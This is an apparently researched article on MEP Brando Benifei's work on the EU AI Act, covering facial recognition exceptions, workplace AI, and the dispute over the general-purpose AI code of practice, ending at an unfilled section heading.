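# Brando Benifei's public statements on AI risk, rights and enforcement

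## Benifei's role and the law he helped to write

Brando Benifei is an Italian politician who has sat in the European Parliament since July 2014. He belongs to the Democratic Party, Italy's main centre-left party, and to the Progressive Alliance of Socialists and Democrats (S&D) group in Parliament. Between 2021 and 2024 he was one of the two members who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, the EU regulation that sets rules for artificial intelligence according to the risk a use or model poses. He has taken public positions on facial recognition, AI at work, the models behind chatbots, industry lobbying, the postponement of the Act's rules and compensation for people whom AI harms. His influence on these issues depended on the offices he held, which changed in 2024.

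Benifei was born in La Spezia in 1986 and represents North-West Italy. He spent his first term on Parliament's employment committee, moved in 2019 to the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection, and in 2020 joined a temporary committee on AI. When the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021, several parliamentary committees wanted charge of it. *European Parliament's legal committee seeks involvement in AI group* (Kroet, 2024) describes how the Internal Market committee and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs came to share the file, with a co-rapporteur each. Benifei was co-rapporteur for the Internal Market committee, and Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of the liberal group Renew Europe, was co-rapporteur for Civil Liberties.

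### What a co-rapporteur can decide

With few exceptions, only the Commission can propose an EU law. Parliament, which voters elect directly, and the Council, where national ministers sit, must then approve the same wording. In Parliament, the committee in charge picks one of its members as rapporteur to draft a report, which in practice is a long list of amendments to the Commission's text. The other political groups each name a shadow rapporteur to negotiate those amendments for them. The committee votes on the resulting report and then, on most major laws, so does the whole Parliament, which gives its negotiators a mandate. They negotiate the final text with the Council and the Commission in closed talks called trilogues. Parliament and the Council must still formally adopt the agreed text.

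A rapporteur therefore has a good deal of influence over where the debate starts and what Parliament concedes at the end, because he decides what goes into the first draft, writes the compromises and speaks for Parliament in the trilogues. But he has only one vote, and his compromises fail without a majority. Benifei also needed Tudorache's agreement to put forward a joint draft.

Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache went through all of these steps with the AI Act. Their 2022 draft report contained no amendments on general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, according to Open Future's *IMCO LIBE draft report*. Parliament still added duties for these models to the position it adopted in June 2023, some months after the release of ChatGPT. Before the committee vote that May, the co-rapporteurs were still adjusting the text to keep the political groups' support, after what Agence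 Europe's *Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei confident of support from European Parliament* calls "long months of internal negotiations".

The trilogues ended on 8 December 2023 after a final round of more than 37 hours. The two committees approved the deal on 13 February 2024 by 71 votes to 8, with 7 abstentions (Agence Europe, *MEPs approve Interinstitutional Agreement on Artificial Intelligence Act*). The full Parliament approved it on 13 March with 523 votes in favour, a majority that *Meet the Europeans behind the world’s first AI regulation* (Rodriguez Martinez and Carnevali, 2024) describes as overwhelming. The Council approved it in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

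The notes to the S&D Group's press release *S&Ds on AI governance* (2026) credit the Socialists and Democrats, Benifei's group, with having led the negotiations. Tudorache and Renew led them too, and the final text also contains provisions that national governments insisted on. These include police exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition, and Benifei had opposed those exceptions. The Act is therefore poor evidence of what he personally wanted, and his own statements are a better guide.

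### The structure of the Act

Most of the Act regulates uses of AI, so the same technique can carry no new duties in a spam filter but be heavily regulated in a hiring tool.

The top tier consists of practices that the Act bans outright, including social scoring. Nobody may rate people over time on their behaviour or personal traits if the rating leads to bad treatment in an unrelated setting, or to bad treatment out of proportion to what they did. For instance, a public authority could not refuse someone a benefit because of a low score based on unrelated online behaviour.

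High-risk systems are legal under certain conditions. For example, the provider of software that ranks job applicants (the company that develops it and puts it on the market) must manage the software's risks throughout its life, examine the training data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the software so that a person can oversee it and override its output. The provider must establish that the software meets these requirements before selling it. The Act calls an employer who uses the software a "deployer". Deployers have lighter duties, such as assigning competent staff to supervise the software and telling applicants that it is used in decisions about them.

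Under the Act, a system is high-risk if its use appears on an annexed list, which includes hiring, exam marking, credit scoring and several kinds of policing. A system is also high-risk if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. Providers of listed systems can avoid the classification by documenting that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task such as sorting incoming files. This exemption does not apply to listed systems that profile people.

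Transparency duties are much lighter. The provider of a customer-service chatbot must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious. Anyone who publishes a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

The Act covers general-purpose AI models in a separate chapter because a model such as the one behind ChatGPT has no single use by which to classify it. Makers of these models must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. More duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The Act presumes such a risk once training uses more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). Makers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and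 reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A code of practice, finished in 2025, sets out how makers can comply.

More than one layer of rules can apply to the same product. If a software firm builds its applicant-ranking tool on another company's chatbot model, the model's maker is responsible for the model and the software firm is responsible for the tool, and they answer to different authorities.

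### Dates and enforcers

The Act's duties start on different dates. The table shows the timetable that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024. The AI omnibus, a 2026 law amending the Act, later changed some of these dates, mainly those for high-risk systems.

| Date in the 2024 text | What starts to apply | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices | National authorities |
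| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of new general-purpose models; deadline for governments to designate their authorities | AI Office for the models |
| 2 August 2026 | Duties for high-risk systems on the Act's list; transparency duties; power to fine makers of general-purpose models | National authorities for systems, AI Office for models |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products; duties for general-purpose models already on sale before August 2025 | National authorities for products, AI Office for models |

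National market surveillance authorities, which also police unsafe products, enforce most of the Act. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for most other breaches. The AI Office, a department of the Commission, oversees general-purpose models, and the Commission can fine their makers up to the same €15 million or 3%. This power to fine was deliberately set to begin a year after the makers' duties did. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, that the Commission sent its first requests for information to some developers about three weeks after the power began.

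Benifei has worried more about the national half of this arrangement. At a meeting with members of national parliaments in Brussels on 15 April 2026, he called the decentralised model a choice with risks and noted that by March, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had designated an authority as their central contact point. He said Germany and Lithuania had each chosen one authority, Spain and Ireland were dividing the work among sectoral regulators, and Austria and Croatia had not named any. He compared the situation with the EU's data protection law, where unequal resources and fragmented enforcement had caused problems, and asked the parliamentarians whether their authorities had enough money and independence. This account comes from *Échange interparlementaire* (Keuten, 2026), a report to the Belgian parliament that summarises the speakers without quoting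 them.

Two more of his answers that day showed a preference for EU-level over national action. He said that the negotiators had given the AI Office much of the responsibility to limit fragmentation, and that recruitment rules should let it compete with private employers for the best specialists, including those with no particular sense of duty or interest in ethics. A French member described a Senate bill under which courts would presume, on certain conditions, that an AI provider had used a copyrighted work. Benifei declined to judge the bill's content but called it problematic because national rules of that kind split the European market. The count of eight is the strongest support for his case. A Portuguese member at the same meeting gave a reason for the delay that no deadline would fix, saying that too few people anywhere are trained in AI policy and that Portugal's designated authority,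 its telecoms regulator, did not yet have the expertise.

### After the 2024 election

Benifei won a third term in June 2024, with about 65,000 preference votes according to the International Institute of Communications' *Brando Benifei MEP*. Italian voters can add these votes for individual candidates on a party's list. Unlike Tudorache, he returned to Parliament, with a reputation on AI but no formal role in applying the Act, because a rapporteur's job ends when the law is adopted.

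Parliament had already set up working groups to follow two earlier digital laws, chaired by the members who had steered each law through, and it did the same for the AI Act. On 14 October 2024 the political groups' coordinators in the Civil Liberties committee approved a joint working group with the Internal Market committee. Bertuzzi (2024), writing for the news service MLex, reported that the former Belgian prime minister Sophie Wilmès was the favourite to co-chair it with Benifei. Two days later Renew instead chose Michael McNamara, an Irish lawyer and former national legislator in his first term in the European Parliament. Kroet (2024), in *MEPs Michael McNamara and Brando Benifei picked as European Parliament's AI overseers*, confirmed both appointments and expected most of the discussions to be closed to the public.

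The first meeting took place on 24 October 2024. *European Commission to brief EU lawmakers on AI Act's implementation progress* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the Commission would brief members on the code of practice, planned guidelines for the banned practices and a scheme for companies willing to comply early. The group meets monthly, and its members come from the two lead committees and from those on legal affairs, industry and culture. It invites and questions officials, companies, consumer bodies, academics and civil society organisations, and sends a co-chair to report to the committees. Later meetings have followed much the same pattern as the first. On 4 February 2026, for example, members heard from drafters of a second code, on labelling AI-generated content, and then from Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, on the omnibus, according to the European Parliament's page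 on the group.

Outsiders can see some of this work when the co-chairs report back. In December 2024 Benifei told the Internal Market committee that "certain measures need to be clarified and strengthened" in the first draft of the code for general-purpose models, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs make their first reports on code of good practice*. The Commission was free to ignore him. The working group cannot fine a company, order the AI Office to open a case or amend the Act. It also examines delegated acts, the detailed rules by which the Commission can update parts of the law, but only Parliament as a whole can veto one. The co-chairs do have regular access to the people applying the Act and a platform from which to criticise them.

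This matters most for the AI omnibus, which reopened the law that Benifei had negotiated. Benifei did not lead Parliament's work on the omnibus. Agence Europe's *EPP and Renew Europe take over task of simplifying AI Act* (2026) reported that the job went in January 2026 to his co-chair McNamara, for the Civil Liberties committee, and to Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right European People's Party, for the Internal Market committee. Benifei was not his group's shadow rapporteur in the Civil Liberties committee either; Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* names the Bulgarian Kristian Vigenin in that role. Parliament approved the omnibus in June 2026.

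Benifei's other posts are mostly outside AI policy. He chairs Parliament's delegation for relations with the United States, which maintains contact with Congress and has no part in writing EU law. The European Parliament identified him as its chair on 4 November 2026, when he issued a statement on the American midterm elections. He is also the S&D's coordinator on the trade committee, where he organises the group's position and negotiates with other groups over who gets which report. Delphi Forum's *Brando Benifei*, a 2026 speaker biography, lists that post along with full membership of the constitutional affairs committee and substitute seats on the internal market and legal affairs committees. A substitute can speak in a committee but votes only in place of an absent full member, so he no longer has a vote of his own on the internal market committee, for which he negotiated the AI Act.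 The Belgian report describes him as co-chair of the working group in April 2026.

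## Biometric surveillance and AI at work

Benifei wanted the AI Act to ban facial recognition in public places outright, but he ended up defending a law that lets the police use it in certain cases. He was more satisfied with the Act's rules on AI at work, but he thought the subject also needed its own law. The Commission had not proposed one by the end of November 2026.

### From the Commission's text to Parliament's ban

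Remote biometric identification means recognising people at a distance. Typically a camera films a street or station, and software turns each face into a set of numbers and compares it with the faces on a list. The police can do this live ("real-time") or search recordings later ("post"). Both methods scan everyone in view, which is why critics call it mass surveillance even when the police want a single suspect. Unlocking a phone with your face does not count, because the phone only checks whether you are its owner.

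The Commission's proposal of April 2021 would have banned the police from identifying people live in publicly accessible spaces, except to search for particular victims of crime, such as missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in 32 kinds of offence, from murder to fraud, if the maximum sentence was at least three years. It would not have banned searches of recordings, or live identification by private companies.

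The co-rapporteurs' draft report of April 2022 left these exceptions unchanged but added a ban on software that predicts whether a particular person will commit a crime. In its statement *EU Parliament's Draft Of AI Act*, the digital rights organisation Access Now welcomed the new ban but regretted that the draft did not also ban predictions about places and groups, or emotion recognition. Its analyst Caterina Rodelli said the biometric exceptions were so broad that the supposed ban was "practically providing a legal basis for this dystopian technology". Benifei wrote the draft jointly with Tudorache, so it does not show that he was content with the exceptions.

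Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States* describes an event held before the European Parliament had settled its position on biometric surveillance. Breyer, then a Pirate Party member of the Parliament, moderated it. Benifei told the 20 campaign groups present that the Commission's proposed ban had two loopholes, private spaces and recordings, and he criticised its exceptions for criminal investigations. He promised to do his best to get "a complete ban in the Parliament", and described the campaign as a defence against "control and fake security pushed by the governments". Svenja Hahn, a German negotiator for Renew, was less hopeful about the final law. She said that Germany was so far the only government in the Council opposed to such surveillance, and that it was opposed because its coalition agreement required it.

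On 11 May 2023 the two lead committees voted 84 to 7, with 12 abstentions, for a position close to what Benifei had asked for. According to the European Parliament's press release on the vote, *AI Act*, they banned all live identification in publicly accessible spaces. They also banned searches of recordings, except when the police were prosecuting a serious crime and had a judge's authorisation. The committees extended the predictive policing ban to systems based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour. They added bans on emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and schools, and on indiscriminately collecting faces from social media or CCTV to build databases.

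The European People's Party (EPP) then tried in the full Parliament to restore the Commission's exceptions. Its amendments would have allowed live identification to search for a missing person, locate a suspect in a serious crime or prevent a terrorist threat. On 14 June Parliament rejected them all and adopted its position on the Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. Benifei said the attempt to undo the groups' agreement had "totally failed" and predicted that the EPP would be constructive from then on, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, MEPs adopt their position*.

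The 499 votes were for the whole position, so they overstate the support for a complete ban. By Benifei's account, a very large majority of the EPP group voted for the text after its amendments failed. The governments therefore knew that the EPP, Parliament's largest group, would accept exceptions.

Benifei nevertheless kept to the position in public. On 15 November 2023, in the last weeks of the trilogues, he told a congress of privacy professionals that Parliament would not compromise on fundamental rights and privacy. He added, "We want an agreement, we feel the urgency", according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, European Parliament will not compromise on fundamental rights*.

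### What the final law allows

The deal of 8 December 2023 replaced Parliament's ban on police use of live biometric surveillance with a ban that has exceptions. The table compares the three versions.

| Police use | Commission, 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning a crowd live | Ban with three exceptions | Ban without exceptions | Ban with three narrower exceptions and more safeguards |
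| Searching stored footage | No ban; duties for high-risk systems | Ban, except to prosecute serious crimes with a judge's authorisation | No general ban; duties for high-risk systems, a required link to a crime, a threat of crime or a missing person, and authorisation for some searches |

Under the final law the police may scan a crowd live only where strictly necessary for one of these purposes:

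- searching for particular victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is either present or foreseeable;
- locating or identifying a suspect in one of 16 kinds of serious offence, such as murder, rape or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

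Even then, a country's police can use live identification only if its national law allows it, so a country can ban it completely. The police must be looking for a specific person. They must first assess the effects on fundamental rights and register the system in an EU database, although registration can wait in an emergency. A judge or an independent administrative authority must authorise each use in advance. In urgent cases the police can start first and request authorisation within 24 hours, but if it is refused they must stop and delete the data. They must notify the national market surveillance and data protection authorities of each use. No decision that has an adverse legal effect on a person may be based solely on the system's output.

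The rules for stored footage are much looser. The police can search recordings in connection with any criminal offence, not only the 16 kinds on the list. If they are searching for a known suspect or a convicted person, they need authorisation within 48 hours from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They don't need authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time, if they rely on verifiable facts linked to the offence. This exemption covers an ordinary use of the technology, identifying an unknown burglar from a picture. The law forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, a threat of one or a missing person. These rules on stored footage are among the duties for high-risk systems, so they did not take effect with the bans in February 2025.

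The AI Act's ban on live identification covers only law enforcement, as it did in the Commission's text. It does not stop a private company, such as a supermarket, from scanning its customers' faces, though data protection law may well forbid this.

Parliament's other demands had mixed results. The law kept the ban on building facial recognition databases by indiscriminate scraping. It also kept the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, but not for the police or border guards, whose systems it classes as high-risk instead. The law's ban on predictive policing covers predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. It does not cover predictions about places, which Parliament had also wanted to ban, and the word "solely" leaves room for software that combines a profile with other evidence. The result is closer to the co-rapporteurs' 2022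 draft than to Parliament's 2023 position.

### The dispute over the compromise

Benifei defended the outcome in a March 2024 interview with the Italian news site Eunews (Baccini, 2024, *Benifei*). He admitted that Parliament "had to be open" to some uses to get an agreement, and that the result fell short of the total ban it had voted for. But he called it a victory because the text was much stricter than the Commission's, much closer to Parliament's position and very far from what the Council wanted.

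Benifei was right that the law is stricter than the Commission's proposal. The number of offences fell from 32 to 16, the minimum sentence threshold rose by a year, and the police gained several new duties. His claim that the rules on live scanning are much closer to Parliament's position is harder to accept, since Parliament had allowed no exceptions and the final law keeps the Commission's three categories of exception.

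Benifei also described the safeguards as stronger than they are. He told Baccini that only a magistrate could activate the exceptions, but the law also allows an independent administrative authority to do so, and lets the police begin without permission in urgent cases. He said that the police could never use the terrorism exception pre-emptively, and that an attack must have happened already or be certain and imminent. In fact, the law allows its use to prevent an attack and requires only a genuine and "foreseeable" threat. Benifei answered that the EU's Court of Justice has defined a terrorist threat narrowly and that judges could stop abuses. He may prove right, depending on how courts apply the exception. His claims about Italy were better supported. He said that the interior minister, Matteo Piantedosi, had begun experiments with live biometric cameras and predictive justice that would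 have to stop, and that Italy had been among the governments most resistant to the Act.

His later account gives Parliament more credit. In *La costruzione dell'AI Act* (Benifei, 2025), an essay for an Italian law journal, he wrote that some governments had insisted on broad exceptions and that Parliament had firmly rejected them, treating the bans as a minimum from which nobody could depart. But the law does allow police exceptions to the ban on live identification, so his 2024 statement that Parliament had conceded some uses to reach a deal is more accurate.

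In the same essay, Benifei briefly describes the case made by the governments he opposed. They worried that the Act would restrict what public authorities could do for security and public order. In a child kidnapping, the kind of case the EPP cited, a live match could show the police where the child is now, while a search of yesterday's footage shows only where the child was. A complete ban would forbid the live search even if a judge approved it. Benifei replied in the essay that facial recognition, predictive policing and sorting people by sensitive traits amplify existing prejudice and discourage people from taking part in democratic life. These are serious harms, but he did not explain why they should outweigh finding a kidnapped child when a court had authorised a short search for one person.

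In Amnesty International's *EU*, a response to the December deal, its adviser Mher Hakobyan said that the three institutions had "greenlighted dystopian digital surveillance in the 27 EU Member States" and that Parliament had given in to the governments. Hakobyan argued that no safeguards can prevent the harm that facial recognition does, citing Amnesty's research in New York, Hyderabad and the Occupied Palestinian Territories. None of these places had the EU's rules, so the research cannot show how well those rules will work. The objection still has some force without the research, because the safeguards limit whom the police may look for and what they may do with a match, but the cameras still scan every passer-by. People who are afraid of being recognised at a protest may stay at home whether or not a judge has signed an order. Amnesty also criticised the lawmakers for letting European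 companies export systems that are illegal in the EU.

### What the Act does for workers

Besides hiring, the Act's high-risk list covers software that helps to decide on promotions and dismissals, allocates tasks according to people's behaviour or traits, or monitors their performance. Employers must supervise such software and tell the affected workers and their representatives before they start using it. The omnibus has delayed these duties. Pannini and Benassi (2026) write in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* that the Act will require human oversight of algorithmic management (the use of software to direct and assess workers) from December 2027.

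Benifei credited Parliament with the high-risk status of hiring and management systems, the duty to inform workers and the ban on emotion recognition, which he said "were not in the original text". This is true of the ban and the duty to inform, but the Commission's 2021 proposal had already classed hiring and management systems as high-risk. He also said that all workers would have to know when an AI system was in use at their workplace, and that unions and employers' organisations would be involved. The duty covers only high-risk systems and only requires employers to inform workers. Parliament's 2023 position would have made employers consult workers' representatives with a view to reaching an agreement, but this was dropped in the trilogues.

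Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions from biometric data such as their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. Software that detects a tired driver does not need this exception, because the Act does not count fatigue as an emotion.

In a survey of telecoms and finance call centres in Britain, where the Act does not apply, Pannini and Benassi found that 81.3% of respondents faced constant voice recording, typically with software that scores the sentiment of the call. Union representatives said the scores could change variable pay by up to 40%. In the EU, the Act would bar an employer from inferring an agent's mood from the sound of their voice in order to set pay. The ban would not cover software that scores only the words in a transcript, because such software does not use biometric data.

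### The proposed workplace directive

In the March 2024 interview, Benifei called for a directive on AI in the workplace. A directive sets goals that each member state must write into its own law, while a regulation such as the AI Act applies directly. He wanted stricter obligations to involve unions and employers' organisations in bargaining, and rules on safety and mandatory training. He said a regulation could not cover everything because the EU lacks full powers over labour. The treaties do limit the EU's powers in this way. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power to harmonise the single market, which does not extend to measures on the rights and interests of employees. A separate power allows the EU to set minimum standards for working conditions, but only through directives.

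There is also a practical argument for a new law. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) write in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that existing rules leave gaps. An EU directive on platform work protects people such as delivery riders from automated decisions, but not ordinary employees. The AI Act does not cover management software that falls outside its definition of AI. Data protection law limits how employers use personal data, but a system can comply fully and still set unreasonable targets or unfair shifts. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an October 2026 EU survey in which 42% of small and medium-sized companies and somewhat larger "mid-caps" used AI or algorithmic management, and 36% named performance monitoring among their current uses.

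Parliament took up the idea in 2025, when its employment committee voted 41 to 6, with 4 abstentions, to ask the Commission for a law. The committee's demands included human oversight of all decisions that algorithmic management systems make or support, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs call for new rules on the use of algorithmic management*. The full Parliament adopted the request on 17 December 2025 by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025). ITPro's *EU lawmakers want to limit the use of ‘algorithmic management’ systems* reports that the requested law would go beyond the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition by forbidding employers to process any data on workers' emotional, psychological or neurological states. It would also forbid them to process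 workers' private communications or track their location outside working hours. The request does not bind the Commission, which had three months to say what it would do or why it refused.

Business associations and large companies opposed the request in a joint statement before the vote, saying that new rules would add complexity and that the plan "risks duplication and incoherence", according to MLex's *Business groups urge EU lawmakers to reject call to regulate AI* (2025). Bitkom, the German digital industry association, also asked lawmakers to reject it. The Confederation of Swedish Enterprise has since argued more generally against new labour legislation. Writing for the confederation in *Competitiveness and quality jobs go hand in hand?*, Lilliehöök argues that the Commission should first show a gap that better guidance or enforcement of existing law could not fill.

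The confederation's test is fair, though the delay to the AI Act makes part of it hard to apply. Nobody can yet know how well the Act's duties on employers work, which is a reason to wait before adding to them. But better enforcement cannot help a worker whose shifts are set by software that the Act does not cover. In those cases, the gap that Aloisi and De Stefano describe already meets the test.

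The Commission has dealt with the issue as part of a wider Quality Jobs Act, which would also cover health and safety, subcontracting and other labour questions. It first consulted unions and employers' organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. The second round ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026, and the Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists more transparent automated decisions and protection from excessive monitoring as aims. Pape's *Towards a quality jobs act* (2026), a July briefing for members of Parliament, noted that it was not yet clear whether the Commission would propose new measures in every area. BusinessEurope, the main European employers' federation, warned against harming competitiveness through excessive regulation. ETUC, the European trade union confederation, said that the plans were not ambitious enough and that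 the non-legislative options the Commission often considers would not bring the change workers needed.

That September, Benifei returned to the subject of training, part of his 2024 proposal, at the Italian engineers' national congress in Trieste. The professions and organisations that have to use AI "must be trained to do so", he said in remarks that Zazoom's *Benifei Pd* (2026) reposted from the newspaper site Quotidiano.net. He added that rules were needed to keep the use of AI ethical and to counter data mismanagement and cybersecurity risks. This was vaguer than his earlier call for mandatory training, as he did not say who should provide it or whether the law should require it. His political group, the S&D, was more specific about legislation, calling for binding rules on job quality at a conference in Parliament on 14 October, according to APA-OTS's *S&D-Konferenz zu hochwertigen Arbeitsplätzen*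 (2026).

On 30 November 2026 Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission executive vice-president responsible for the file, hoped the Commission would adopt its proposal in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management. Parliament and the Council would then still have to negotiate it.

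## General-purpose AI: the code of practice, lobbying and international rules

In the debate over general-purpose models, Benifei was arguing about a few large developers, most of them American, rather than particular uses of AI, as he had with cameras and workplaces. The question was whether the EU should bind these companies by law or accept their promises. Parliament won binding duties in 2023, and in 2025 he tried to stop a voluntary code from narrowing those duties.

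### The 2023 dispute over binding rules

On 17 April 2023, less than five months after the release of ChatGPT, Benifei and Tudorache published an open letter about very powerful AI. Several shadow rapporteurs from the EPP, the Greens, the conservative ECR group and Benifei's own S&D joined them, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European Parliament co-rapporteurs call for a high-level global summit*. The MEPs promised rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", another name for general-purpose models, and asked Commission president Ursula von der Leyen and US president Joe Biden to convene a global summit to agree on preliminary principles (Members of the European Parliament, 2023).

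A month later, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman threatened to pull the company out of the EU over the draft Act. DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation* (2023) reported that he withdrew the threat within days. After Parliament's vote in June, Benifei contrasted the EU's "concrete response" with Big Tech companies "sounding the alarm over their own creations", as quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*.

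The main threat to Parliament's position came from governments. On 18 November 2023, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper asking for a code of conduct instead of legal duties for foundation models, with sanctions only after repeated breaches. They argued that the risks lie in how people apply AI, not in the technology itself, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023) attributed their position to pressure from AI companies in their own countries.

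On 15 November, before the paper appeared, Benifei said that negotiators could perhaps end the deadlock by taking foundation models out of the text and leaving them to a future AI council and to implementing acts, the Commission's detailed rules for carrying out a law. He added, "But delegating is not the desired scenario". He was firmer after OpenAI's board abruptly dismissed Altman on 17 November. He told Reuters that the episode showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements brokered by visionary leaders" (*Sam Altman’s ouster brings EU regulatory debates into the limelight*, 2023).

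The three governments' position had some merit, since the same model can help a doctor or a fraudster and its maker cannot foresee every use. But a company that builds a product on someone else's model cannot examine how it was trained. Parliament's negotiators therefore accepted a code only alongside some basic duties, such as giving those companies technical information. They also wanted binding rules on testing and cybersecurity for models with systemic risk. Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that Spain, negotiating for the Council, told Parliament's negotiators on 27 November that it would not go beyond codes of conduct. Six technology and industry associations wrote to the negotiators the same day, asking for "a process of co-regulation".

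The governments conceded in the final trilogue eleven days later. Fox (2023) described the result in *Base model regulation in the AI Act* as binding rules "instead of a mere voluntary commitment". The code remained, but as a way for companies to comply with legal duties.

### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 of the AI Act sets the duties for makers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk when its training takes more than 10^25 operations. A machine performing a million billion operations a second would need over 300 years to do that many, so only very large training runs reach the threshold.

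The amount of computation is only a rough measure of what a model can do, so the maker of a model above the threshold can argue that it exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. It considers factors including the model's abilities and how many people and businesses use it.

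Makers must test these models, including through adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make a model do something harmful, such as explaining how to build a weapon. They must also assess and reduce the risks of developing, selling and using a model, report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

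Makers who publish their models for anyone to download are exempt from some of the Act's other duties, but not from these.

Article 55 does not list the risks that makers must assess. Elsewhere, the Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition leaves much open, including whether a company must test its model for racial bias.

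The code of practice was supposed to answer such questions. A company that signs the code can use it to show that it complies with Article 55, while one that refuses must show the AI Office another adequate way of complying. Whoever wrote the code's list of risks would therefore largely decide what signatories had to test for.

### The drafts and the March 2025 letter

Independent experts wrote the code of practice for the AI Office. Benifei's first criticisms were about how well outsiders could check the companies' work. In December 2024 he told the Internal Market committee that the information companies shared should make it possible to assess a model's biases and its compliance with data protection law. Agence Europe reported that his working group also wanted an independent expert to assess each model's systemic risks and the company's measures against them.

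On 17 February 2025, Benifei told the committee that he still had "serious concerns" about the second draft of the code of practice, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*. He was worried about the transparency of training data and whether companies building on the models could get information about it.

The third draft, published in March, raised a more basic problem by making it optional to consider some risks that the earlier drafts had treated as systemic. The table compares the drafts, as David Meyer described them in Fortune that month, with the final code.

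| Version | Large-scale discrimination | Election manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Systemic risk | Systemic risk, as part of large-scale disinformation |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Systemic risk | Systemic risk, as part of large-scale manipulation |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Optional | Risks to democratic processes optional; "harmful manipulation" still compulsory |
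| Final code, July 2025 | Makers must consider it when identifying risks, but need not find it systemic | "Harmful manipulation" compulsory; other risks to democratic processes treated like discrimination |

On 25 March 2025 Benifei and seven other negotiators of the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues, 2025), they objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". They warned of what might follow if the companies behind the most influential models adopted more extreme political positions, made foreign interference or election manipulation easier, or restricted freedom of information.

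The signatories came from four political groups, including the EPP, which had fought Benifei over facial recognition. Carme Artigas, who had led the negotiations for the Council as a Spanish minister, also signed. The letter was therefore good evidence of what people on both sides of the trilogues thought they had agreed. But Tudorache did not sign, and Artigas had left office and could no longer speak for the 27 governments.

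They based their legal argument on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which mentions fundamental rights and society as a whole, and on recital 110, a passage in the Act's explanatory preamble that gives discrimination, disinformation and harm to democratic processes as examples. A model's capabilities or reach determine whether Article 55 covers it. Once it does, they argued, the maker must assess every systemic risk the model may pose. In their view, the drafters had confused the test for coverage with the list of risks to assess, and had wrongly used that test to shorten the list.

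They also objected on constitutional grounds. The EU's Court of Justice has held that only the legislature can decide the essential elements of a law, and they cited its judgment annulling rules on surveillance of the EU's sea borders. They argued that a code could not reinterpret what Parliament and the Council had agreed, and that Virkkunen should reject it if it did.

The letter quoted the part of the definition about fundamental rights but omitted the requirement that a risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models. Much weaker software can discriminate against job applicants, so the drafters could reasonably doubt that discrimination met this requirement. Recital 110 supports Benifei's reading, though a recital only helps to interpret a law and cannot create a duty.

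The court judgment is also an imperfect precedent because it concerned binding rules, while the code is voluntary. But a company could have followed the third draft, ignored discrimination and still cited the code as evidence of compliance. Benifei was right that this would have weakened the Act in practice.

In a joint letter, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights organisation, and other groups also argued that model makers could refuse to tell companies building on their models anything about optional risks the makers had not selected (CDT, 2025). A European firm making a hiring tool might then have to look for bias in the underlying model without the maker's help.

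A Commission spokesperson told Fortune that it would answer the letter in due course and would not take a position until the final draft. Benifei, who had met the AI Office's experts on the day he sent the letter, said, "I think the issues we raised have been considered."

### What the final code changed

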